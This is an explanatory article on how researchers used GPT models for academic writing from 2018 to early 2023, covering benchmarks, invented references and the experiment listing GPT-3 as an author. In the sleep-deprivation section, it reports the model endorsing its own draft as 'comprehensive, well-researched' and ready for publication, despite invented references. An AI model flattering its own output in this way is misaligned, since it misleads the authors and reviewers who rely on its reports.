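# How researchers used GPT language models for academic writing, editing and reviewing, 2018 to early 2023

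## The GPT models and how researchers could use them

GPT (Generative Pre-trained Transformer) is a family of language models from OpenAI. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it, and a transformer is the type of neural network the GPT models use. OpenAI published the first GPT in June 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. It released ChatGPT, a version that people could converse with in a web browser, in November 2022, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Over those years, researchers began to use the models to draft and revise their papers, search and summarise the literature, and comment on manuscripts. Studies of this use differ considerably in method, and many of the differences reflect what the models could do at the time and who had access to them.

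### Predicting the next word

Byun and Stuhlmüller, whose non-profit Ought built the literature search tool Elicit on GPT-3, list in an essay for the OECD the probabilities GPT-3 gave for the next word after "The dog chased the": 12% for "cat", 6% for "man", 5% for "car" and 4% for "ball", with the rest spread over other words. To write a sentence, GPT-3 draws one word from that distribution, adds it to the text and computes a new distribution for the next word. More precisely, it works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word.

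In training, the program makes the same prediction throughout a large body of text. It predicts each token from the ones before it, then adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual next token more likely. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the paper on the first GPT by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, gives the goal as maximising the sum of log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁) over every token uᵢ in the text, where k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. This sum measures how probable the model considers each token and does not measure whether the text is true.

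A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, "cat" stays twice as likely as "man". At 0.5 it becomes four times as likely, and close to zero the program writes "cat" almost every time. Low temperatures suit tests that other people should be able to repeat. At higher temperatures the output varies more from run to run, so a study that prints only its best output can make the model look better than it usually is.

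### Writing tasks as prediction

Users can word many tasks as text for the model to continue. To get a summary, the user pastes in an abstract and adds "In one sentence:". To get a revision, the user pastes in a clumsy paragraph and adds "The same paragraph in plainer English:". A question followed by "Answer:" works the same way. The web has many passages with this structure, and *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, describes models that learn tasks from such "naturally occurring demonstrations".

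Whether the trick works depends heavily on the size of the model. Byun and Stuhlmüller show a prompt (the text a user gives the model) that begins with two definitions and the words they define, "A quotient of two quantities: Ratio" and "Freely exchangeable or replaceable: Fungible". The third line defines a person or thing that precipitates a change, but leaves out the word. GPT-2 continued with "A firestorm later", while GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters, wrote "Catalyst".

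Few-shot prompting means putting several worked examples in the prompt, without changing the model itself. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues the training on a smaller set of texts and changes the parameters. It usually took thousands of examples or more, and in 2020 it still gave better results on most benchmarks. Brown and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model can exploit accidental regularities in a narrow dataset, so its score on that dataset may overstate how well it does the underlying task. This warning applies to any model fine-tuned on scientific papers.

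### Why the models invented references

A language model can fabricate a reference, citing a work that does not exist, because it generates references without looking anything up. References are easy to imitate because surnames, year, title, journal, volume and pages come in a fixed order. After training on a great many reference lists, a model gives high probability to a surname common in the field, then to a title of the right sort, then to a journal that prints such titles. Fabricated references read as smoothly as real ones because the model produces both in the same way. Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden (2023), in *The promise and peril of generative AI*, a feature in *Nature*, add that errors are most likely on technical topics, where the model may have had little text to train on.

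Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that errors follow from fitting a model to a body of text, even if the text contains no mistakes, so word-by-word prediction may not be the root cause. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and an error otherwise. The rate at which the model writes errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections that are usually small. The classifier has little basis for judging facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. Later training could teach it to abstain, but most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I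 don't know", so guessing scores better than abstaining.

This account explains invented references less well than invented birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the earlier paper that the birthday result builds on, found no statistical reason for a model to invent publications, since a publication tends to appear in the training text more than once. Perhaps many specialised papers appear too rarely for that to help. Another possible cause is that errors build on each other. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that a model is trained to continue correct text but in use continues its own output, so one wrong token can lead to more errors. If a model gets the first author of a citation wrong, there may be no real paper that fits what it has written.

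Putting the right information in the prompt reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) shows formally that an association that is very frequent in the training text can outweigh the evidence in the prompt. Summaries and edits are therefore also prone to this error, even though the prompt contains the source text. It is unclear how much each of these mechanisms contributed to the references that GPT-3 and ChatGPT made up.

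### From GPT to ChatGPT

The first GPT was hardly a writing tool, and using it required programming. Radford and colleagues trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books, in sequences of 512 tokens, and then fine-tuned it separately for tasks such as answering exam questions and classifying sentences.

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but held back the full model of 1.5 billion parameters, citing malicious uses such as fake news and spam. In the same announcement, OpenAI conceded that the model could perform poorly on "highly technical or esoteric" content. According to OpenAI's later timeline, it released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. (The original announcement gave the first two as 117 and 345 million.)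 The full model followed on 5 November 2019, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Because OpenAI published the model's trained parameters (weights), anyone with the skill and the hardware could run GPT-2 free of charge and fine-tune it. People without the skill could try it on TalktoTransformer.com, which Adam King put up in May 2019.

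OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model. On 11 June 2020 it opened a programming interface, or API, through which a customer's software sends a prompt to OpenAI's computers and gets the continuation back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) describes the initial access as a free two-month private beta, which people had to apply to join. Academics had a separate programme, which by September had tens of thousands of applicants and what OpenAI (2020) called "a very limited number of researchers". The programme gave priority to work on fairness and representation. OpenAI (2021) ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021 and let developers in supported countries sign up directly. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) lists Cuba, Iran and Russia among the countries still excluded.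 Account holders could also type prompts into the Playground, a web page that required no programming.

The original GPT-3 continued text, and an instruction is only one more piece of text to continue. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI changed this:

1. Contractors, about 40 in all, wrote model answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
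2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings.
3. The team trained the language model further, using the second model's predictions as a score to maximise.

Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. In one of the paper's datasets of prompts from OpenAI's customers, 6.6% asked for a rewrite and 4.2% for a summary, but the figures do not separate academics from other customers.

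OpenAI sold the instruction-trained models under names like text-davinci-002 and, from late November 2022, text-davinci-003. It later classed these two as GPT-3.5, but many users kept calling them GPT-3. A 2022 paper that reports results for "GPT-3" may therefore have used the original model or one that followed instructions much better, and readers need the full model name to tell which.

ChatGPT opened on 30 November 2022. It was free, and anyone who could register could use it by typing. Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden note that OpenAI limited its knowledge to 2021 and earlier and gave it no access to the web, so it could not check references. Early in 2023, OpenAI announced a $20-a-month subscription that promised faster responses. According to Willison's *OpenAI: Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, programmers got access to the same model, as gpt-3.5-turbo, on 1 March 2023. GPT-4 followed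 two weeks later.

| Model | Available from | Main way in | Price per 1,000 tokens | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | own programming | none | 512 |
| GPT-2 | February to November 2019 | download; TalktoTransformer.com | none | 1,024 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci, the largest) | June 2020 by application; November 2021 by sign-up | API, Playground | $0.06; $0.02 from September 2022 | 2,048 |
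| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | API, Playground | $0.02 | about 4,000 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | web page | free, or $20 a month | about 4,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | API | $0.002 | about 4,000 |

Context length is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both the prompt and the answer. OpenAI's documentation gave 4,000 for text-davinci-003, which a user questioned in the forum thread *Does the text-davinci-003 model support 4000 or 4096 tokens?*. Microsoft (2023) gives 4,096 as the original default for GPT-3.5. GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens is about 1,500 words, so an author who wanted a revision about as long as the original could submit about 750 words at a time. The model then revised each passage without access to the rest of the paper. According to OpenAI, current models can handle up to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

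Price was a smaller obstacle. Revising a 6,000-word paper takes about 8,000 tokens of input and as many of output, which cost 96 cents at Davinci's older price. This fell to 32 cents after the price cut announced in *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022), and to about 3 cents with gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's *Pricing* page of January 2023 also offered new users $18 of free credit, enough for some 675,000 words with Davinci. At the page's rates, fine-tuning on 1,000 abstracts of 250 words each would have cost about $40. At the July 2026 prices in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), the cheapest GPT-5.6 model would process the text of the same 6,000-word revision for about one cent.

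### What access did to the evidence

Before ChatGPT, a researcher who wanted to write with one of the stronger GPT models needed either an OpenAI account or a product that someone else had built on the model. Those with an account had to program to do anything beyond the Playground. The people who met these conditions were not representative of scientists as a whole. *Could AI help you to write your next paper?* (Hutson, 2022), a *Nature* article published four weeks before ChatGPT's release, quotes two researchers who prompted GPT-3 directly for help with their papers, and both were computer scientists. The neuroscientist in the article used Elicit. The scarcity of historians and chemists in the record before late 2022 therefore reflects access more than how useful the models would have been to them.

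OpenAI reviewed each product built on its models before it could go live, and it considered software that generated large amounts of free text from any prompt especially open to misuse. A general drafting tool was probably harder to get approved than one that summarised abstracts. OpenAI kept the review until it released gpt-3.5-turbo, according to its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*.

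ChatGPT removed most of these barriers at once, but only fifteen weeks passed between its release and GPT-4's. Studies from those weeks tend to be harder to repeat than work on GPT-2, because ChatGPT's web page had no temperature setting and OpenAI kept updating the model, so the same prompt could go to a different version a month later. Researchers who used GPT-2 could program, and the model wrote much worse than ChatGPT, but anyone can still download the same weights and rerun the tests.

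## Benchmark studies of models trained to write parts of papers

The earliest published attempts to have a GPT model write parts of scientific papers came mostly from computer scientists, who could download GPT-2 and fine-tune it on papers. They gave the model part of a paper, had it write an abstract, title or citing sentence, and compared the result with the human authors' version. They tested the models on other people's finished papers, so the results mainly measure how close a model came to existing text. Two teams also used the output in their own papers, one for the abstract and one for the title.

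### Abstracts from GPT-2

Seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Subramanian, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write abstracts, described in *On Extractive and Abstractive Neural Document Summarization with Transformer Language Models*. They used GPT-2's design but trained the model from scratch on scientific papers. The preprints in their main dataset averaged about 6,900 words, and the model could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, so a separate program first picked out important sentences. The team then rearranged each training paper to give the introduction, the selected sentences, the abstract and finally everything else. From these texts, the model learned to write an abstract after an introduction and a set of key sentences. For a new paper, the team supplied those two parts and a marker for the start of the abstract, and the model continued from there. The model also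 wrote the abstract of their own paper, based on an earlier draft, and they say so in a note.

In spring 2020, a public challenge invited researchers to apply language technology to a collection of over 59,000 articles on COVID-19 and related diseases. Tan, Kieuvongngam and Niu (2020), who all worked in biology laboratories at Rockefeller University, tried two methods in *Automatic Text Summarization of COVID-19 Medical Research Articles using BERT and GPT-2*.

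The first method copied sentences from an article. It used BERT, a Google model poorly suited to writing text, to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. A program then grouped sentences with similar lists and took the one nearest the centre of each group.

For the other method, the team extracted nouns and verbs as keywords and fine-tuned DistilGPT-2, a smaller version of GPT-2, to turn them into an abstract. The model was trained both to predict the abstract token by token from the keywords and to pick which of four abstracts matched them, with the first task given twice the weight of the second. The team used 31,246 training examples and a single graphics processor. In the example the paper prints, the keywords follow the wording and order of the human abstract, so the model started with most of the content words, which an author who had not yet written an abstract could not supply.

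### How a false summary can score well

Both teams scored their output with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a generated text shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the number of matches divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the number of matches divided by the length of the generated text. The F score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

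One of Tan and colleagues' reference abstracts ends with the sentence, "Complications may include electrolyte disturbances, acute renal failure, and compartment syndrome." After one round of training, their model wrote, "Complications include electrolyte disturbances, kidney failure, and gastrointestinal compartment syndrome." The sentences have 11 and 10 words and share eight, so recall is 8/11 (0.73), precision is 8/10 (0.80), and the F score is 0.76. But the generated sentence is wrong because, as Tan and colleagues point out, compartment syndrome is not a gastrointestinal condition.

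Small changes to the sentence show how little the score depends on the error:

| Sentence | Words shared with the reference | ROUGE-1 (F score) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's sentence | 8 of 10 | 0.76 |
| The same without "gastrointestinal" | 8 of 9 | 0.80 |
| The model's sentence with "renal" for "kidney" | 9 of 10 | 0.86 |
| The reference with "not" after "may" | 11 of 12 | 0.96 |

Removing the false word raises the score by 0.04, while replacing "kidney" with "renal", which doesn't change the meaning, raises it by 0.10. The highest-scoring sentence in the table contradicts everything in the reference.

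Copying also tends to raise ROUGE scores, because a human abstract shares many words with the paper it summarises. In Subramanian and colleagues' main test, the model that wrote abstracts from the introduction and key sentences reached a ROUGE-1 of 41.6 (papers usually multiply the score by 100). The program that only copied sentences reached 42.3, and taking the first ten sentences gave 35.5. Tan's team likewise found that copied sentences scored higher than GPT-2's abstracts. When they had GPT-2 always choose the most probable word, its scores stayed about the same, but the text became much less readable.

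Neither team recruited outside judges. Tan's team thought the GPT-2 abstracts read well and that ROUGE undervalued them, but at least one reversed a finding. The human-written abstract reports that two proteins of the chikungunya virus suppress an antiviral defence in insects. In one generated version, the proteins are themselves antiviral and could suppress the infection. Subramanian's team warned that their model could produce "imaginary content", and that checking it would take highly trained readers with time to study the papers.

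### Sentences that cite another paper

Luu, Wu and colleagues (2020) did recruit such readers for *Explaining Relationships Between Scientific Documents*. They wanted a model to explain in one sentence how two papers are related, for use in literature search and writing tools. Few datasets of such explanations existed, so they used sentences in which one paper cites another. They took 622,000 of these sentences, each citing exactly one paper, from 154,000 computer science articles.

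If t is the citing sentence, S′ the citing paper without that sentence and C the cited paper, the model should make P(t | S′, C) as high as possible. GPT-2 could not take in two whole papers, so the team had to choose extracts. The procedure had three steps:

1. They trained the smallest GPT-2 further on 4.8 million abstracts and paragraphs from scientific papers, which gave a model used to scientific prose.
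2. They fine-tuned this model on the citing sentences. Each example held up to 450 tokens from the citing paper, 450 from the cited paper and 100 for the sentence itself, with markers in between.
3. For a new pair of papers, the model wrote a sentence, drawing each token only from the most probable candidates, which together held 90% of the probability.

For comparison, they built a search program that found the most similar pair of papers in the training data and reused the sentence in which one cited the other.

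The team then asked 37 researchers in language processing, most of them graduate students, whether each sentence was correct and whether it was specific. The judges saw the abstracts of both papers. The table gives the share of "yes" answers next to the ROUGE-L scores.

| Sentence | ROUGE-L | Correct | Specific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the GPT-2 model | 8.7 | 64% | 72% | 55% |
| Reused by the search program | 9.8 | 46% | 75% | 40% |
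| From the citing paper itself | (reference) | 72% | 81% | 68% |

The search program scored higher on ROUGE-L, but the judges rated the GPT-2 model much higher on correctness. The choice of papers may partly explain the disagreement, since the ROUGE-L scores cover the whole test set, while the judges saw only papers from their own field. On those papers, the GPT-2 model also scored higher on BLEU, another measure based on shared word sequences.

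The judges' figures also have problems, because judges rejected more than a quarter of the real sentences. When Luu and colleagues paired real sentences with a randomly chosen cited paper from the same field, judges called 46% of them correct. Evidently a sentence could pass if it was on roughly the right topic, at least with judges who had only the abstracts.

Two members of the team therefore checked 50 of the model's sentences, consulting the full papers where the abstracts were not enough. They found 11 correct (22%), 7 too vague and 32 incorrect. In one incorrect sentence, the model wrote that the citing paper had trained a system on two text collections, but that paper was an analysis that involved no training. The 22% is not strictly comparable with the judges' 64%, because this check used different raters and a three-way scale, but it is probably closer to what an author would find.

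The team also tried to improve the model by replacing the cited paper's abstract with a list of its 100 most distinctive words. They generated many candidate sentences and kept the one that best matched the technical terms in the cited paper. ROUGE-L rose from 8.7 to 12.3, and the number of correct sentences from 11 to 13 out of 50.

In their review of the field, *Automatic Related Work Generation*, Li and Ouyang (2022) call GPT-2's short context a severe bottleneck for this task. They add that authors often cite several papers in one sentence, which Luu's set-up excludes.

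### Titles from abstracts

Titles are easier to test, because an abstract fits in the prompt and a judge can read both in a minute. In *Transformers Go for the LOLs*, Chen and Eger (2022) fine-tuned six models on abstracts and titles from a set of almost 33,000 papers in language processing and machine learning. The six included GPT-2 and three versions of BART, a Facebook model that reads a complete text and then writes a new one.

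Fifteen annotators, mostly master's students, read 230 abstracts and picked the two best and two worst titles for each from a set that included the human title. A title's score is the number of "best" votes minus the number of "worst" votes, divided by the number of annotators, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A BART model already trained to write one-sentence news summaries averaged 0.197, the human titles 0.181 and GPT-2 −0.013.

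Annotators chose human titles most often as among the best, but they also chose them as among the worst more often than BART's, so the comparison doesn't quite show that BART wrote better titles than people. Chen and Eger found that the badly rated human titles tended to contain words missing from the abstract. The human authors knew the rest of the paper, but annotators may have thought these words were made up.

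ROUGE matched human judgments poorly here as well. Another BART model, first trained to write news summaries of several sentences, ranked second of the six on ROUGE but last with the annotators. Its titles averaged 15 tokens, against 8 for human titles, and often broke off at the length limit. Chen and Eger used the recall version of ROUGE-1, which does not penalize extra words, so long titles had an advantage.

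When ChatGPT came out, the researchers tested it on 100 abstracts from a December 2022 conference, which it could not have seen in training. They asked it for one funny and one ordinary title per abstract, and five annotators ranked these alongside BART's titles and the human-written one. For ordinary titles, the average quality rank, where 1 is best, was 2.25 for BART, 2.30 for ChatGPT and 2.85 for the humans. ChatGPT needed only a one-sentence instruction to match BART, which had been fine-tuned on tens of thousands of titles. ChatGPT's funny titles, such as "OREO-LM: The Creamy, Crunchy, and Smart Way to Answering Open-Domain Questions", were the funniest in the test but ranked worst for quality, at 3.62. A later version of ChatGPT lost to the earlier one in 25 of 40 comparisons.

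Chen and Eger titled their own paper by merging and editing two of several titles that ChatGPT suggested. Their test did not allow choosing among suggestions or changing the wording.

### Writing with suggestions

In *Sparks*, Gero, Liu and Chilton (2021) studied people who had that freedom. They recruited 13 graduate students, 12 of them working on PhDs, from climate science, computer science, political science, psychology and public health. Each student chose a topic from their own research and spent 15 to 20 minutes writing roughly the first 100 words of a "tweetorial", a series of tweets that explains a topic to the general public. Tweetorials are science writing, but they are much looser than journal articles and have no citations or results section.

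The students could ask for "sparks", short sentences that the largest GPT-2 model completed from openings such as "One application of {topic} in the real world is". The researchers did not fine-tune the model, after finding that further training on science writing made little difference. They raised the probability of less common words to make the sentences more specific, and made each suggestion begin with a different word. In a separate test, people with a background in the relevant field rated the sentences for coherence from 0 to 4, and the average was 3.7 for computer security but 2.1 for automata theory.

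The students requested an average of 17 sparks each and marked 5 as useful. In interviews, seven of the 13 said the sparks helped them phrase detailed sentences, six said they helped with ideas or angles, and four said they helped them see how a lay reader might understand the topic. The researchers had designed the tool to suggest ideas, so the demand for phrasing surprised them. One student, who was writing about deprivation indices, said the system put "ideas that were already in my head" into concise form. Another built three consecutive tweets almost entirely from sparks.

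Five students complained that the model got their topic wrong. For example, a psychologist writing about "regulatory fit", a theory of motivation, got sentences about government regulation. Three students mentioned factual errors, including a false statement about what logistic regression estimates. They could spot these errors because they were writing about their own field.

Several students thought the sparks had saved them time, but Gero and colleagues couldn't confirm this because they had no comparison group writing without the tool and did not have readers rate the finished texts. The percentages are also rough, since only 13 people took part. The study does show a plausible way for an author to benefit from a model that is often wrong, which is to discard most of its sentences and reword the rest.

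### Systems that were not GPT

Several of the best-known tools from these years did not use GPT models. Semantic Scholar, a search engine run by the Allen Institute for AI, began showing one-sentence summaries called TLDRs ("too long; didn't read") in November 2020. Cachola, Lo and colleagues (2020) describe the research behind them in *TLDR*. They fine-tuned BART on summaries of computer science papers and, because they had fewer than 2,000 of these, also trained it on 20,000 titles.

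To check accuracy, Cachola and colleagues asked researchers by email to rate generated summaries of their own papers from 1 (false or misleading) to 3 (mostly correct). Twenty-nine people replied, rating summaries of 64 papers, and the average was 2.5. Researchers know their own papers better than hired judges do, but those who replied may not be typical. They also compared two human summaries of the same paper, one by an author and one adapted from a peer review. On average, only 15% of the words used in either summary appeared in both, so a good summary can score badly when it is judged by its word overlap with another good summary.

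Semantic Scholar's information page, quoted in infoDOCKET's *Semantic Scholar Launches TLDR Beta Feature* (2020), said its TLDR summaries used "the latest GPT-3 style NLP techniques". A later page, *Our Product*, mentions only "NLP techniques"; by then the summaries covered nearly 60 million papers. According to *Could AI help you to write your next paper?*, the TLDR model has about 400 million parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest GPT-3. The same article describes researchers who rewrote paragraphs with Wordtune, from AI21 Labs, or turned notes into abstracts with Generate, from Cohere. In *Neural Academic Paper Generation* (2019), Demir, Mutlu and Özdemir used other transformer models to generate the source code of whole computer vision papers.

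This makes "GPT use" hard to count. Someone who read TLDRs every day in 2021 was using a language model but not GPT, regardless of what the website implied. A product built on GPT-3 could leave the name out, and its users might not know which model they had. Some research papers are also unclear cases, since Subramanian's model used GPT-2's design but none of OpenAI's training. A count based on names or advertising can therefore be too high or too low, and a survey question about "AI writing tools" covers more than the GPT family.

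### What a score can tell an author

Benchmark scores are most useful for comparing systems on the same test, and some do this well. Chen and Eger found that COMET, a score trained on human ratings of translations, ranked their title-writing systems much as the annotators did, with a correlation of 0.93. When they used it to choose between titles for the same abstract, as an author with several candidates would need to do, agreement with the annotators fell to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Training a new score on the annotators' choices raised the agreement only to 0.28.

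The tests also fixed the input, whereas an author can add to it, for example by starting the sentence and so deciding much of what it should say. When Luu's team supplied the first three words of the citing sentence, the BLEU score for the rest of it reached 21, compared with 10 to 13.5 for whole sentences.

An error matters more when the author is less likely to catch it. Authors can see at a glance that a title is wrong for their own paper, but they may need an hour of reading to detect a wrong sentence about someone else's paper. GPT-2 failed most often at writing sentences about other people's papers. None of these studies measured whether a model saved an author time or improved a finished paper, and the human judges of citing sentences and titles saw only computer science papers.

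Researchers still build collections of human-written summaries to test models against. *Not too long do read* (2025) introduces one for judging one-sentence summaries by current language models, and argues that science needs its own datasets because its documents are long and its vocabulary is specialised. Researchers now also commonly have a second language model grade the output. Such a grader can recognise that "kidney failure" and "renal failure" mean the same thing, which ROUGE cannot. It would still need the full papers to catch the errors in Luu's citing sentences, since human experts who saw only the abstracts missed many of them.

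## Papers that researchers had the model draft

From 2022, a few researchers had a GPT model draft a new paper, published the result and described how they had produced it. Their accounts show the prompts and the mistakes more fully than most of the benchmarks, which compared generated text with existing papers. But each account covers only one or two topics, and the authors chose the topics and usually judged the text themselves.

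### GPT-3 as first author

Early in 2022, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a doctoral researcher at Gothenburg University who studies uses of AI in psychiatry, asked GPT-3 in one sentence to write a 500-word academic thesis about itself, with scientific references and citations in the text. The output read so much like the introduction to a real paper that she and her adviser, Steinn Steingrimsson, decided to generate the rest. She describes the experiment in Scientific American's *We Asked GPT-3 to Write an Academic Paper about Itself* (2022).

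The researchers prompted GPT-3 separately for the introduction, methods, results and discussion. They went no further than the third output, and they did not edit the text or pick out the best parts. Generating the paper took two hours. The limit on outputs made it harder to make the model look better by choosing among them, though someone still had to read an output and decide whether to ask for another.

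The researchers chose GPT-3 as the topic partly because little had been written about it, and partly because mistakes about GPT-3 would do less harm than mistakes about a disease. They wanted to know whether the model could produce a paper at all, and did not require the paper to be accurate.

The journal's submission form required a last name for the first author, GPT-3, so Osmanovic Thunström entered "None". She listed OpenAI as its affiliation and gave her own and Steingrimsson's contact details. When the form asked whether all authors consented to publication, she put the question to GPT-3 in a prompt, got "Yes" back and ticked the box. She did the same for the question about conflicts of interest. She writes that she and Steingrimsson laughed at themselves for treating GPT-3 as sentient when they knew it was not.

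The pair posted the paper on the French preprint server HAL in June 2022 as *Can GPT-3 write an academic paper on itself, with minimal human input?* The abstract calls GPT-3's descriptions of itself "a significant advance over previous systems". Osmanovic Thunström's account mentions no test of any other system, so the claim seems unsupported.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, found factual errors in the opening paragraph. GPT-3 had described itself as a platform for training and deploying AI models, listed image recognition among its uses, and cited a 2016 source for the view that it was a "game changer", although it came out in 2020. The newsletter's author conceded that short prompts without worked examples had put the model at a disadvantage. The topic probably did too, since the original GPT-3 was trained on text written before it existed.

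One journal rejected the paper after review. Osmanovic Thunström told Stokel-Walker that a second journal accepted it, with GPT-3 as an author, after she rewrote it for the reviewers (*ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, a 2023 news article in *Nature*). The rewritten version may be the paper that she and Steingrimsson published in 2023, although that paper describes a new experiment.

### A review of sleep deprivation

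For the new experiment, they used text-davinci-003 in OpenAI's Playground and treated it like a junior colleague, asking it to make the choices an author would make. They first asked which of OpenAI's models was best for writing a scientific paper. The output was Davinci, with the claim that it had been "specifically trained on scientific literature". This was misleading, because GPT-3's training text came mostly from the general web.

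They then asked for suitable settings and stayed close to the answer:

- **Temperature 0.7**, which allows some variation between runs.
- **Top-p 0.9**, the same restriction to the most probable tokens that Luu's team used.
- **Best of 5**, which makes OpenAI's computers generate five texts and return the one with the highest average probability per token.

The authors decided to take the first output each time. But with "best of" set to 5, the software had already generated five outputs and discarded all but the most probable, which was not necessarily the most accurate.

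Asked for a topic, the model proposed the effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive function. Its first draft had 582 words without the references. Much of it repeats that lack of sleep impairs attention, memory or decision making, with the same few citations after each sentence. The authors found it too short and too shallow for a review article, and revised it in several rounds:

1. They pasted the draft back in and asked for suggestions. The model proposed a longer introduction, more research from 2021 and 2022, and a discussion of how to improve sleep.
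2. They turned each suggestion into a new prompt, and had the model complete the references for each new passage. They left out an introduction that mostly repeated the previous one.
3. They asked whether the result was ready for a peer-reviewed journal. The model answered that it was, and called the text "comprehensive, well-researched, and well-structured".

When asked for recent research, the model described a study by "Lopez et al. (2023)", although OpenAI had released the model in November 2022. The references also changed each time the model wrote them out, so it was evidently generating each one afresh. "Kato et al. (2021)" was first a randomised study in the journal *Sleep*, then a systematic review in *Sleep Medicine Reviews*, and finally a review with another title in a different volume. In the last list, three papers dated 2021, 2022 and 2023 had the same volume and article number.

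The authors then checked the references by hand. They reported 23, of which 14 were real but had the wrong year, 4 were real but credited to the wrong author, and 6 were invented. These counts add up to 24, so either the total or one of the counts must be wrong, but either way about a quarter were invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also separates invented papers from real papers with wrong details. The distinction matters because readers can usually still find a real paper by its title when the year is wrong.

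The researchers thought the review's statements were broadly accurate but acknowledged that someone would have to read the cited studies to see whether they supported those statements. When they asked the model which references were inaccurate, it identified some and missed others.

### The test against the authorship criteria

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires authors to meet all four of its authorship criteria. Osmanovic Thunström and Steingrimsson tested the model against each one and concluded that it could meet them.

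| Criterion | What the authors counted as meeting it |
|---|---|
| Substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to its data | The model suggested the topic and the settings |
| Drafting the work or revising it critically | The model wrote the review and proposed improvements |
| Final approval of the version to be published | The model answered "Yes" when asked if the text was ready |
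| Agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work | The model answered "Yes" when asked if it agreed |

There is a good case for crediting the model with drafting, since it wrote the review. Its role in conception is more doubtful, because although it picked the topic of sleep deprivation, the review is only an example in a paper about authorship, and the two humans thought of the authorship question. They also had the model design a clinical trial, and they praise the resulting "case–control study" on vitamin D and influenza. A case–control study isn't a clinical trial, because it compares people who already have a disease with people who don't.

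The only evidence that the model approved the paper and accepted accountability for it is the answers it generated. "Yes" is a likely continuation of a polite request to collaborate, especially for a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. It would count as approval only if there were some reason to think the model would have refused a bad paper. The experiment suggests it would not have, because the model approved a text with invented references and then accepted responsibility for verifying its sources. The researchers don't report asking the same question about a deliberately poor draft, or asking it many times to see whether the answer changed.

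The researchers report that ChatGPT "consistently failed" the criteria at the initial prompt. ChatGPT is closely related to text-davinci-003 and no less able to take responsibility for a paper, so the difference in their answers more likely reflects how OpenAI trained each model to respond.

Accountability also continues after publication. The model kept nothing from earlier requests, so the researchers had to paste the entire paper back into the prompt before asking about it. If a reader reports an invented reference, a person has to investigate and correct it, whatever the model has agreed to.

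The paper anticipated part of this objection. It says that if the criteria implicitly require an author to be a person with legal status, the model will fail however well it performs. It points out that the criteria don't state this requirement and date from 1978, when nobody had to consider machines that write. It also cites a check of 186 publications in which only 61% met the same criteria.

This reply doesn't resolve the accountability problem, which would remain even if authors did not have to be human. A company isn't human either, but it can correct its publications and bear the consequences if they are wrong. The 61% suggests that journals enforce the criteria loosely, not that a model meets them. Matt Hodgkinson of the UK Research Integrity Office, speaking in a personal capacity, told Stokel-Walker that a tool might make a significant scholarly contribution, but that the real obstacle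 was the need to agree to authorship and take responsibility.

The journal had accepted the paper with GPT-3 as an author, but the publisher's new policy then required the authors to remove the model from the byline. They asked GPT-3 about the removal and report that its response was favorable.

### ChatGPT in the list of authors

By late January 2023, Stokel-Walker had found "at least four" published papers and preprints that credited ChatGPT. One of them, the HAL preprint, listed GPT-3 as an author rather than ChatGPT. Another was an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice*, whose editor said the credit was an oversight that he would correct. The other two were a preprint on medical education, with ChatGPT as one of 12 authors, and an article in *Oncoscience*.

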